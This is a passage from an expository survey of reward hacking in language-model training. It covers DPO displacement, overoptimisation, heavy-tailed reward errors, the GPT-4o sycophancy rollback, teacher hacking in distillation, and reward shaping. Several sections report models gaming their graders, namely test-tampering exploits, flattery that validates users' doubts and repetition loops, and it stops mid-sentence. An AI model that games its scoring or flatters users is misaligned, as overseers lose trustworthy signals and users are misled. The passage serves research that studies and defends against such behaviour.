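Each pair of answers thus becomes a supervised learning example, and training needs no grader or fresh samples. β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) acts as the model's implicit reward for an answer y, and pairs that this reward ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates.

In a model with a separate logit for each program, the softmax rule from earlier gives the gradients of log π(w) and log π(l) the same probability terms. These terms cancel when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other, so the update raises the preferred program's logit, lowers the rejected program's logit by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

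An ordinary label update for the correct program also pushed the exploit down. DPO on a pair containing the correct program and the honest failure does not, because the exploit is not in the pair. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two programs it compares. Consider two models that both started from the usual 30%, 69% and 1%:

| Model after training | Correct program | Honest failure | Exploit | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
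|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.55 |
| B | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.55 |

Both models make the correct program ten times as likely as the failing one, so their losses are equal, but in model B the correct program's probability has fallen by two thirds.

If each program's logit could change independently, training on this pair would never produce model B. A real network could produce a similar result because its logits depend on shared parameters. Suppose training can change only one number, v, and each program's logit increases by v times the program's length. Let the faulty program have length 1, the correct program length 2 because it handles an extra case, and the exploit length 5. The judge prefers the correct program, which is longer than the faulty one, so training raises v. At v = 1, the correct program has a probability of 40% and the exploit 27%. At v = 2, the correct program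 falls to 7% and the exploit rises to 91%. Meanwhile, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 to 0.60.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the loss of probability by preferred answers, and produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it in both training and test data, and links it to pairs whose two answers have similar meanings. In the length example, the correct program and the failure are more like each other than either is like the exploit, and training amplifies the small difference between the correct program and the failure.

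Displacement is not always harmful. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers before DPO begins, so any movement away from that model tends to make those answers less likely. The freed probability could go to better answers that are not in the data, or to worse ones. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer that never appears in the data gets no preference signal. DPO therefore cannot directly distinguish these two outcomes.

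### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A year after introducing DPO, Rafailov and a larger group tested whether removing the reward model had also removed overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), they trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference between answers. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

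Under all three methods, summaries improved and then got worse as models moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. No pair had yet appeared twice, so repeated training on the same examples cannot explain the decline. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest declined less, particularly with IPO.

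Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold scores. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the shape of the curve is better established than the formula.

Developers could not have spotted the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was closely related to summary quality. This meets the definition of reward hacking, because the measured loss improved while the intended result got worse. It also happened with fixed data that the model could not influence.

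Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The data contain one preference for y₁ over y₂ and one for y₂ over y₁, and y₃ never appears. If the starting model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too, whether the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 or nearly all the probability is on y₃. In a slightly larger artificial task with one preference pair, all three training methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

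Length accounted for part of the overoptimisation in the summaries. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and distance from the starting model, but overoptimisation remained. The experiments mainly used one dataset, with fairly small models and an AI judge, although another model and another dataset showed similar trends.

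### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

If the harm comes from answers outside the data, one remedy is to keep adding the model's current answers to it. Methods such as online DPO sample new pairs during training and send them to a judge. If the model drifts towards long answers that exploit the training signal, those answers start to appear in the pairs, and a careful judge can reject them.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that learning from fresh samples often gives better results, but still argues for work on fixed data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that online methods need frequent judgements from a person or a reward model, and avoiding that expense is the main reason to stay with fixed data. The paper adopts a compromise in which the current model writes a batch of answers before training starts or resumes, and developers mix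 the resulting pairs with older ones.

*OffSeeker* (2026) argues for using fixed pairs to train research agents, whose long attempts are expensive to generate. An earlier version of the agent made several attempts at each task. The developers paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. The pairs stay fixed during training, but the developers chose them by score, as in filtered fine-tuning, so they reflect any flaw in the scorer.

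*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO works regardless of which model wrote the answers, which makes it convenient for training on old data. The paper also notes that no theoretical guarantee connects a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) studied a related setting where the fixed data were scored attempts at mathematics problems instead of preference pairs. They updated a model many times on one batch of attempts at 1,000 problems. Accuracy rose quickly over dozens of steps, then stopped improving while the model's probabilities kept drifting. A tighter KL limit only lowered the best accuracy. When the researchers used the over-trained model to teach a copy of the original, the copy did as well or better with much less drift, which showed that much of the earlier drift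 had been unnecessary.

Fresh pairs provide evidence about new answers, but they bring back the risk that comes with scores. In a pair written by the starting model, the exploit has only a 2% chance of appearing. A judge that looks only at test results would choose the exploit when it did appear, and the updated model would then write more exploits for the judge to choose. The value of fresh sampling therefore depends on whether the judge can recognise the exploits that appear during training.

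### Low test error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, proves that a reward model can have a low average error on test data and still lead to these problems. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how far a policy's true return falls below the best possible. Regret here ranges from 0 for the best achievable return to 1 for the worst.

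The paper calls a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if two conditions together always guarantee a regret below L. The reward model must have an average error of at most ε on that distribution, and the policy must be optimal for the reward model. The main results are as follows:

- If the data give every action in every situation some probability, a small enough ε makes them safe. But the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest case.
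- For any fixed ε, the data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the data rarely cover what it does.
- If there are enough bad policies that behave in completely different ways, no data distribution is safe. The data cannot cover all of them well.

In a small example, a chatbot receives a dangerous request. The true reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for a harmful answer. Harmful answers in one odd style make up 0.1% of the data. The reward model scores this style 2 instead of 0 but is right about everything else, so its average error is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The policy that maximises the learned reward always answers in the odd style, so its regret is 1. Lukas, who co-wrote the paper, gives a similar example in a summary of it, where harmful answers use a cat emoji in place of every space.

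The paper proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model uses the odd, harmful style with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses. With β = 0.1, the best penalised policy uses the harmful style about half the time once that style's score reaches 1.69. An average error of only 0.0017 is enough to produce this score. In general, an answer with starting probability q needs an excess score of about β log(1/q) to reach a probability of one half, but its error is multiplied by q in the average. As q gets smaller, the required score grows slowly and the answer's contribution to test error approaches zero.

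These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. The results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their reward model was useful on typical answers but misleading on the ones it selected from hundreds.

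### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the largest errors matters, as well as the average error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. If the starting model's measured reward has a heavy tail, the paper proves that some policy can reach any given average reward, however high, with a KL divergence from that model as close to zero as desired. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and the true value has a light tail, such a policy is no more useful than the starting model.

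To see how, suppose a policy obtains an error of at least t with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This adds about 1 to the average reward for any large t. The cost depends on how rare such errors were at the start:

| Chance that the starting model's error exceeds t | KL cost at t = 100 | KL cost at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.036 | 0.0008 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 0.94 | 1.0 |

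With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same average reward with an ever smaller KL penalty by hacking less often but more extremely. The penalty does not prevent this because it depends on how much the probabilities of outputs change, not on how implausible their rewards are. With the light tail, the penalty for gaining that reward does not approach zero.

The paper also proves that if the error is independent of true value, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true value rise without limit. This agrees with Gao's calculation for independent normal noise.

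Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. For one model, they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in reward. These reward models therefore did not seem vulnerable to the extreme failure.

The researchers think that real errors probably depend on true value, which removes the guarantee for light tails. They also note that the dangerous policies in their theorem are one family among many that score highly, so training need not find them. An upper limit on the reward rules out the catastrophe, but ordinary hacking can still occur. In the three-program example, no reward exceeds 1.0, yet the exploit reaches 65% when β is 0.05.

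### When people reward the wrong answer

All these results concern how well a learned reward follows a reward taken as true. Human judgements can also differ from what the designers want, and a reward model that predicts such judgements perfectly will reproduce the difference.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

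The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

When the total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and user approval, a flattering reply can outscore an honest one even if both signals are measured without error. Suppose the honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 1.0. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.88 to 0.65. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.76.

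Thumbs ratings apply to single replies, but comparisons between two replies have the same problem, because a person may prefer a flattering reply to an honest one. More data would help a reward model predict that preference, and training would then produce flattery more reliably.

The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the quoted passages do not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes in the update. According to Futurism, the company had some warning from outside the reward signals but disregarded the expert testers who had reported a problem with the model's behaviour.

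## Token-by-token teaching on the model's own outputs

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model gives feedback on every token of the student model's own output, so the student can influence the feedback it gets. This helps separate two explanations of reward hacking. If sparse feedback causes hacking, feedback on every token should prevent it, but hacking should persist if the cause is the model's influence on its own grading.

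### Whose text the teacher reads

The simplest way to learn from a teacher is to imitate text that the teacher wrote. On average, the usual label loss then differs only by a constant from the forward KL divergence,

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(v) · log(q(v)/π(v))

where q(v) and π(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v after the same prefix (the prompt and the text so far). On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence,

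KL(π‖q) = Σ π(v) · log(π(v)/q(v))

at prefixes the student wrote. The forward version penalises a student for neglecting tokens the teacher would write. The reverse version penalises it for writing tokens the teacher considers unlikely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that the direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices.

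Scoring a student on its own text lets it practise recovering from its mistakes. Song and Zheng trace this idea to DAgger, a 2011 method that asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. A learner that copies the expert's examples with a small error rate ε can, in the worst case, accumulate error proportional to εT² over T steps, because one early mistake may leave it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task. DAgger improves on this worst case if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

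Comparing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position is expensive, so developers often compare only the token that the student wrote. That token, y, gets the advantage

a = log q(y) − log π(y)

and training makes it more likely if a is positive and less likely if a is negative. This is a separate score for each token, so the feedback is dense but still scalar. As Song and Zheng note, a negative score doesn't identify a better token. It raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities, so a good alternative that the student almost never writes gets little help.

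### Why a loop looks like agreement

Suppose a student model has started repeating a sentence. It gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99, and the teacher, given the same repetitions, assigns it 0.98. The penalty for that token is log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A reasoning token to which the student gives 0.5 and the teacher 0.3 has a penalty of about 0.51 nats, 50 times as large. Training therefore does little to discourage the repetition, while strongly discouraging the uncertain reasoning step.

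Loops also distort the average penalty. A 400-token answer with 40 reasoning tokens of this kind and 360 tokens penalized 0.01 nats each has an average penalty of 0.060 nats per token. If the student adds 8,000 repeated tokens, the average falls to 0.013, although the total rises from 24 to 105 nats. A developer who tracked only the average would conclude that the student was becoming more like the teacher.

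In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern while training student models on mathematics problems. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it. In one case, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

The researchers took repeated passages from real responses and varied the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher 63-fold and made the teacher more certain of its prediction. When the teacher continued the student's loops by always choosing its most likely token, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. DAgger assumes that the expert recovers from the learner's mistakes, and that assumption fails here.

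The damage depended on how closely the teacher and student models matched. When Qwen3-8B taught the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy on nine benchmarks stayed at 6.9%. Responses averaged 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of them lacked a final answer in the required format. With a closely matched pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the same method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%.

Yu and colleagues call the failure "student-induced teacher hacking", because the student lowers the divergence by changing the teacher's context. The incentive is less direct than the name suggests, because in their training rule each token's advantage depends only on that token. The token that starts a loop therefore gets no credit for the agreement that follows. They conjecture that loops emerge from the interaction between training and the teacher's signal. Updates on other tokens may make loops more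 common through shared parameters, and there may be little to discourage a loop once it has begun.

Another rule does credit each token with the agreement that follows, and could reward loops more directly. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that developers usually avoid it because the variance of its updates can, in the worst case, grow with the fourth power of the response's length, compared with the square for the token-level rule.

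### An oracle, a teacher and a student

Measuring whether a student exploits its teacher requires a standard better than the teacher. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) treats a third model, the oracle, as the truth. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers and students were smaller T5 models, with 77 million to 800 million parameters.

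In the first stage of the experiment, the teacher and the student both learned from responses that the oracle wrote, for example to 25,000 summarisation prompts. In the second, the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities on a larger set of 200,000 prompts. The researchers tracked the student's distance from the teacher, which served as the proxy, and its distance from the oracle, which corresponds to the gold score in the reward-model experiments. They define teacher hacking as the student getting closer to the teacher while getting further from the oracle.

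Teacher hacking appeared when the student made 50 passes over a fixed set of responses written by the teacher. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because the researchers measured both distances on prompts that neither stage of training had used. The student had learned to imitate the teacher more closely on new prompts too, and this included copying the teacher's errors.

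Hacking did not appear when every batch used fresh responses. This held whether the teacher or the student wrote them, so the benefit did not depend on training the student on its own outputs. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the benefit to greater diversity in the data. More varied prompts or a larger fixed set of responses also reduced hacking.

### Collapse with a teacher that writes well

Later experiments found that training on fresh text from the student, which had looked safe, can also fail. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared two pairs of models. In the successful pair, the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model as the student. In the other pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives results on three years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

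| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

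The training curves did not reveal the failure, because the loss settled as smoothly in the failed run as in the successful one. To find the cause, the researchers took the students' responses from before training and ranked them by the teacher's average advantage. JustRL-1.5B gave higher scores to correct and shorter responses. Qwen3-4B gave its highest scores to overlong, repetitive ones, almost all of them incorrect, although it seldom wrote such text itself. The quality of a model's own writing therefore does not reliably predict how well it grades another model's writing.

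Training then amplified these preferences. The researchers compared the student's loss on the tenth of the original responses that the teacher scored highest with its loss on the tenth the teacher scored lowest. Over training, the gap between the two widened by about 26 in the failed run and 0.07 in the successful one.

If the problem is that training reinforces bad responses, excluding them should help. The researchers tested this by ignoring the loss on every response that reached the length limit, while keeping the same teacher and data. The student recovered from its early degeneration, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though only about 10% of responses still contributed to training. The same change added 2.58 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.51 with an 8-billion-parameter one, where accuracy fell on two of the four benchmarks.

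Supervised fine-tuning before distillation prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.38%. Some of that gain came from starting with a stronger student. Cui and colleagues favour the explanation that this student rarely wrote the responses that the teacher overrated, so training had few of them to reinforce.

Even in the successful runs, Cui and colleagues found no AIME problem that a trained student could solve and the original model could not, after giving the original up to 1,024 attempts and checking the solutions by hand. Training mainly made correct answers more frequent. The teacher's detailed feedback reinforced what the student already tried, much as a score does in reinforcement learning.

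### Why fresh text helped in one experiment and failed in others

Tiapkin and colleagues' students had already learned from the oracle before distillation began, while the students that collapsed were base models without that training. Cui and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests that this difference matters a great deal. The earlier tasks, summarization and translation, also left little room for a model to get stuck in a loop, whereas the later students could write thousands of tokens.

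The studies also used different feedback. Tiapkin and colleagues compared the full next-token distributions, with forward KL in their main plot, while the 2026 experiments on collapse mostly scored only the token the student wrote. Because the studies differ in all these ways, they don't show how much each difference contributes.

The findings are compatible if the teacher makes two kinds of error. It makes some errors on ordinary text, and a student copies these more closely with each pass over the same examples. Fresh, varied text reduces that problem. The teacher makes other errors on text that it would seldom write. Fresh samples from a weak student can contain more of that text, which exposes the student to more of those errors.

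### Wrong answers that score well

Teachers also score ordinary solutions wrongly, not only extreme cases such as repetition. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from students in the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 families and compared correct and wrong responses to the same prompt, using the sum of the log-ratios between student and teacher. A lower sum means distillation favours the response.

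The wrong response ranked higher on 21.7% to 65.6% of prompts, depending on the models and the task. The rate was above 50% in only 4 of the 25 combinations of models and task, all of them Qwen3 models answering knowledge questions. It never exceeded 39% for mathematics. Larger teachers were not reliably better. On one set of graduate-level questions, the rate rose from 59.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher to 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

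These figures measure the signal before training, not how many wrong answers a student would learn. Length may also affect them, because a sum over tokens tends to favour shorter responses. Still, a teacher that ranks wrong answers above correct ones on a third of prompts is an unreliable grader, even if it scores every token.

### Reward hacking or unfamiliar text

Fu and colleagues describe the repetition problem as unreliable guidance from the teacher on prefixes that are common for the student but rare for the teacher. Cui and colleagues call it reward hacking. The two descriptions are compatible, since the teacher's signal can be wrong because the text is unfamiliar, and the student can then learn to exploit that error.

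Cui and colleagues support their reading by rewriting the objective. At a given prefix, minimising the reverse KL divergence is the same as maximising

E[log q(v)] + H(π)

where the average is over the student's choice of token and H(π) is the entropy of the student's distribution. The teacher's log-probability acts as a reward, and the entropy term encourages variety. In the failed run, the student learned to produce what this reward favoured, and its responses became worse to read and almost never ended.

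However, the case is mixed under the definition used for test tampering. Accuracy in the failed run rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Only 0.6% of responses ended before the limit, so nearly all the correct answers must have come from responses that were cut off. The run counts as reward hacking if the designers wanted complete, readable solutions, but the evidence is weaker if they cared only about the answer. In Yu and colleagues' badly matched pair, accuracy did not improve.

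A repetition loop also differs from the test-tampering program. Further training on a score keeps favouring tampering, but reverse KL reaches its minimum only when the student matches the teacher, and the teacher, Qwen3-4B, showed no severe repetition. The first few repetitions incur a high penalty because the teacher gives them low probability. Training can therefore get stuck in a loop before it reaches the objective's optimum, which would explain why a better starting point avoids the problem. If a grader rewards tampering too highly, a better starting point might only delay the failure.

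Some of the trouble comes from differences in tokenization. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. The two models can split the same text, such as the marker that opens a reasoning section, into different tokens. The teacher then assigns a low probability to the student's first token, even though it would have written the same text.

Standard distillation raised the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%, and ignoring the problematic tokens raised it to 40.7%. Fu and colleagues' remedy, which compares the two models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, reached 41.7% without ignoring any. In this experiment, most of the improvement over standard distillation came from fixing a mismatch in notation. When training alternated between mathematics and a household-task game, ignoring the problematic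 tokens raised the mathematics average only from 34.8% to 36.6%, while comparing several tokens raised it to 41.7%.

### Whether more supervised tokens help

A student model can do better when some of its per-token feedback is dropped, which suggests that dense feedback is not valuable in itself. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and discarded the signal from randomly chosen tokens. The student scored 30.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when it learned from all tokens and 38.4% when it learned from a random 80% of them.

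The researchers suggest that a small student cannot absorb so many noisy signals. A student as large as the teacher scored 71.2% with all tokens and 72.6% with 30% of them. In the paper's introduction, the researchers say that the advantage disappears at this size, but in the results section they treat the 1.4-point gain as evidence that it persists. The gain is about seven of the 500 problems, so it could be due to chance.

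Part of the noise comes from the log-ratio. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is log 10, or about 2.3. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001 give the same advantage, although the token is unlikely under both models. When Zhao and colleagues trained on only the 10% of tokens with the largest absolute advantages, such tokens made up 20.6% of the selection but 49.8% of its total signal. Replacing them raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

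Yu and colleagues found that the choice of tokens mattered more than their number. In the badly matched pair, training on the 60% of positions where student and teacher agreed most left accuracy at 7.2%, while training on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.6%. Responses also grew from about 22,400 to 29,700 tokens, so the accuracy gain did not come with fewer loops.

Their full method, TIDE, makes two further changes. It replaces a negative advantage a with 2(exp(a/2) − 1), which never falls below −2. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.00001, the original advantage is −10.8 and the new one is −1.99. TIDE also trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens wherever the student gives them little probability. Accuracy rose to 20.3%, and the average response length fell to 7,294 tokens. These results suggest that showing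 the student what to write instead helps more than adding scores for what it wrote.

### Learning from written feedback

The teacher does not have to be a stronger model. In the self-distillation method of *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model attempts a task, receives a written critique and tries again. The model with the critique then teaches the same model without it, so that the model's first attempts improve.

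A teacher that outperforms the student can still give harmful updates. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, with common self-distillation objectives, a small step towards a better teacher need not raise the student's average reward, and illustrates this with two different correct programs. For reverse KL, a step changes each program's logit in proportion to π(a − ā), where π is the student's probability for the program, a is the program's advantage, and ā is the student's average advantage. For forward KL, the change is q − π, where q is the teacher's probability, just as if q were a training label.

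| Program | Reward | Student | Teacher | Reverse-KL update | Forward-KL update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct program | 1 | 30% | 5% | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 69% | 40% | +0.23 | −0.29 |
| Second correct program | 1 | 1% | 55% | +0.05 | +0.54 |

The teacher succeeds 60% of the time and the student 31%, but the reverse-KL step makes the failure more likely because the teacher's preferred solution is too rare in the student's outputs to gain much probability. The student's reward falls at first, though it would reach the teacher's level after enough steps. The forward-KL step raises the reward immediately. The paper proposes a forward cross-entropy loss on text the student wrote, and proves under local assumptions that moving towards a better teacher with this loss improves the student.

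Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, studied training that combines a pass-or-fail reward with a teacher's token-by-token signal. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student, given the correct answer. The two signals pushed in conflicting directions at about 40% of tokens. Training on simple mixtures of them could collapse, and with Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics it did so within 500 steps. This is a failure of stability, since the task reward itself dropped, but it means developers cannot rely on the pass-or-fail reward to cancel the teacher's errors.

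The clearest route to hacking in self-distillation comes from what its token scores add up to. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, show that, under a standard assumption about how the model uses feedback, the scores for a response y to a prompt x with feedback f sum to

log( p(y | x, f) / p(y | x) )

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely the response becomes once the model has seen the feedback. Correct reasoning can raise it, but so can habits unrelated to the task. If favourable feedback makes a model ten times as likely to write a confident closing sentence, a response with that sentence gains about 2.3 nats whether or not the program works. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that uses other examples in the batch to isolate the part of the score specific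 to the input. Their derivation shows that generic habits can earn reward at every token, but not how often trained models acquire them.

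## Splitting one score into steps and criteria

Developers can also make feedback more detailed without a teacher, by splitting one reward into smaller rewards for progress, reasoning steps, passed tests or separate criteria. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a common belief that such dense rewards leave a model less room to hack, but there is a well-known counterexample from before language models.

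### Bonuses for progress

Reward shaping adds small bonuses to a reward that would otherwise come only at the end of a task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) recounts this in lecture slides on reward shaping.

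Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, and each metre of approach earns 1 point. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. Riding a circle that comes within 80 metres of the goal and returns to the start earns 20 points, and the agent can repeat it forever. After six laps it has earned 120 points, more than it would have earned by riding straight to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this problem. Let s be the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. A safe bonus has the form

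F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each situation a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each reward count γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that no other form is safe in every environment.

The proof that these bonuses are safe depends on a cancellation. Over two steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

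[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle situation cancels out. Over T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), and if γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the ride gets longer. If the task can end, designers must give every final situation a potential of zero, or the agent could gain by choosing where to stop.

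Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal. Without discounting, a circle earns 20 points while the bicycle approaches the goal and loses 20 while it moves away. With γ = 0.99 and a lap of ten steps, the lap earns 9.6 points, but it also delays the ride to the goal, which reduces the value of the ride's bonuses from 100 to 90.4. The total is 100 with or without the lap, so circling earns nothing extra.

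The theorem guarantees that a policy that was optimal under the original reward remains optimal after shaping. If tampering with tests was optimal under the original reward, it still is.

### Choosing answers by their steps

In language models, the smaller rewards usually come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known comparison of step feedback with feedback on final answers. In earlier work on school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar final performance, but that step feedback made models less likely to reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

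Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human preferences) and more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They judged each solution only up to its first mistake, so the labels for a wrong solution showed only that it was wrong and where the first mistake was. The reward model learned to predict these labels, and it scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

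To test the reward model, the researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had it pick one per problem. Its picks were correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size, even when the large model supplied both. This is good evidence that locating the mistake helps a reward model learn.

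"Let's Verify Step by Step" used step scores to choose among solutions from a frozen model, not to train that model, so its results are not evidence about reward hacking in training. Lightman and colleagues said that improving the model with reinforcement learning was outside the scope of their work. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 1,860 samples moves the output distribution by about 6.5 nats. A flaw in the scorer matters only if the frozen model happens to write something that triggers it.

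### Padding and stopping early

A policy gradient can make such responses common. Which responses it reinforces depends on how developers combine the step scores. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the step scored 0.2 contains a real mistake.

| Response | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four steps | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
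| The same, plus five trivial steps scored 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| The first step alone | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Adding trivial steps, such as restating the question, raises the sum from 2.9 to 7.4 without fixing the mistake. The minimum stays at 0.2, so padding doesn't improve that score. But a response can score higher under either the minimum or the product by stopping after its first step, before attempting the difficult part.

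Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) observed a failure of the first kind in *Stop Summation*. When they credited each step with the sum of later scores, training made "thinking" steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely. The model learned to write only thinking steps and never solved the problem. Their alternative gives the weakest step's score to every step up to that point. On the same example, this made every step less likely, especially the first incorrect one. It also keeps the total reward within the range of a single step's score, regardless of response length.

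In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used this minimum rule to compare two scorers trained on the solutions that Lightman and colleagues had collected. One also learned from the human labels, while the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model gave to marking each step right or wrong.

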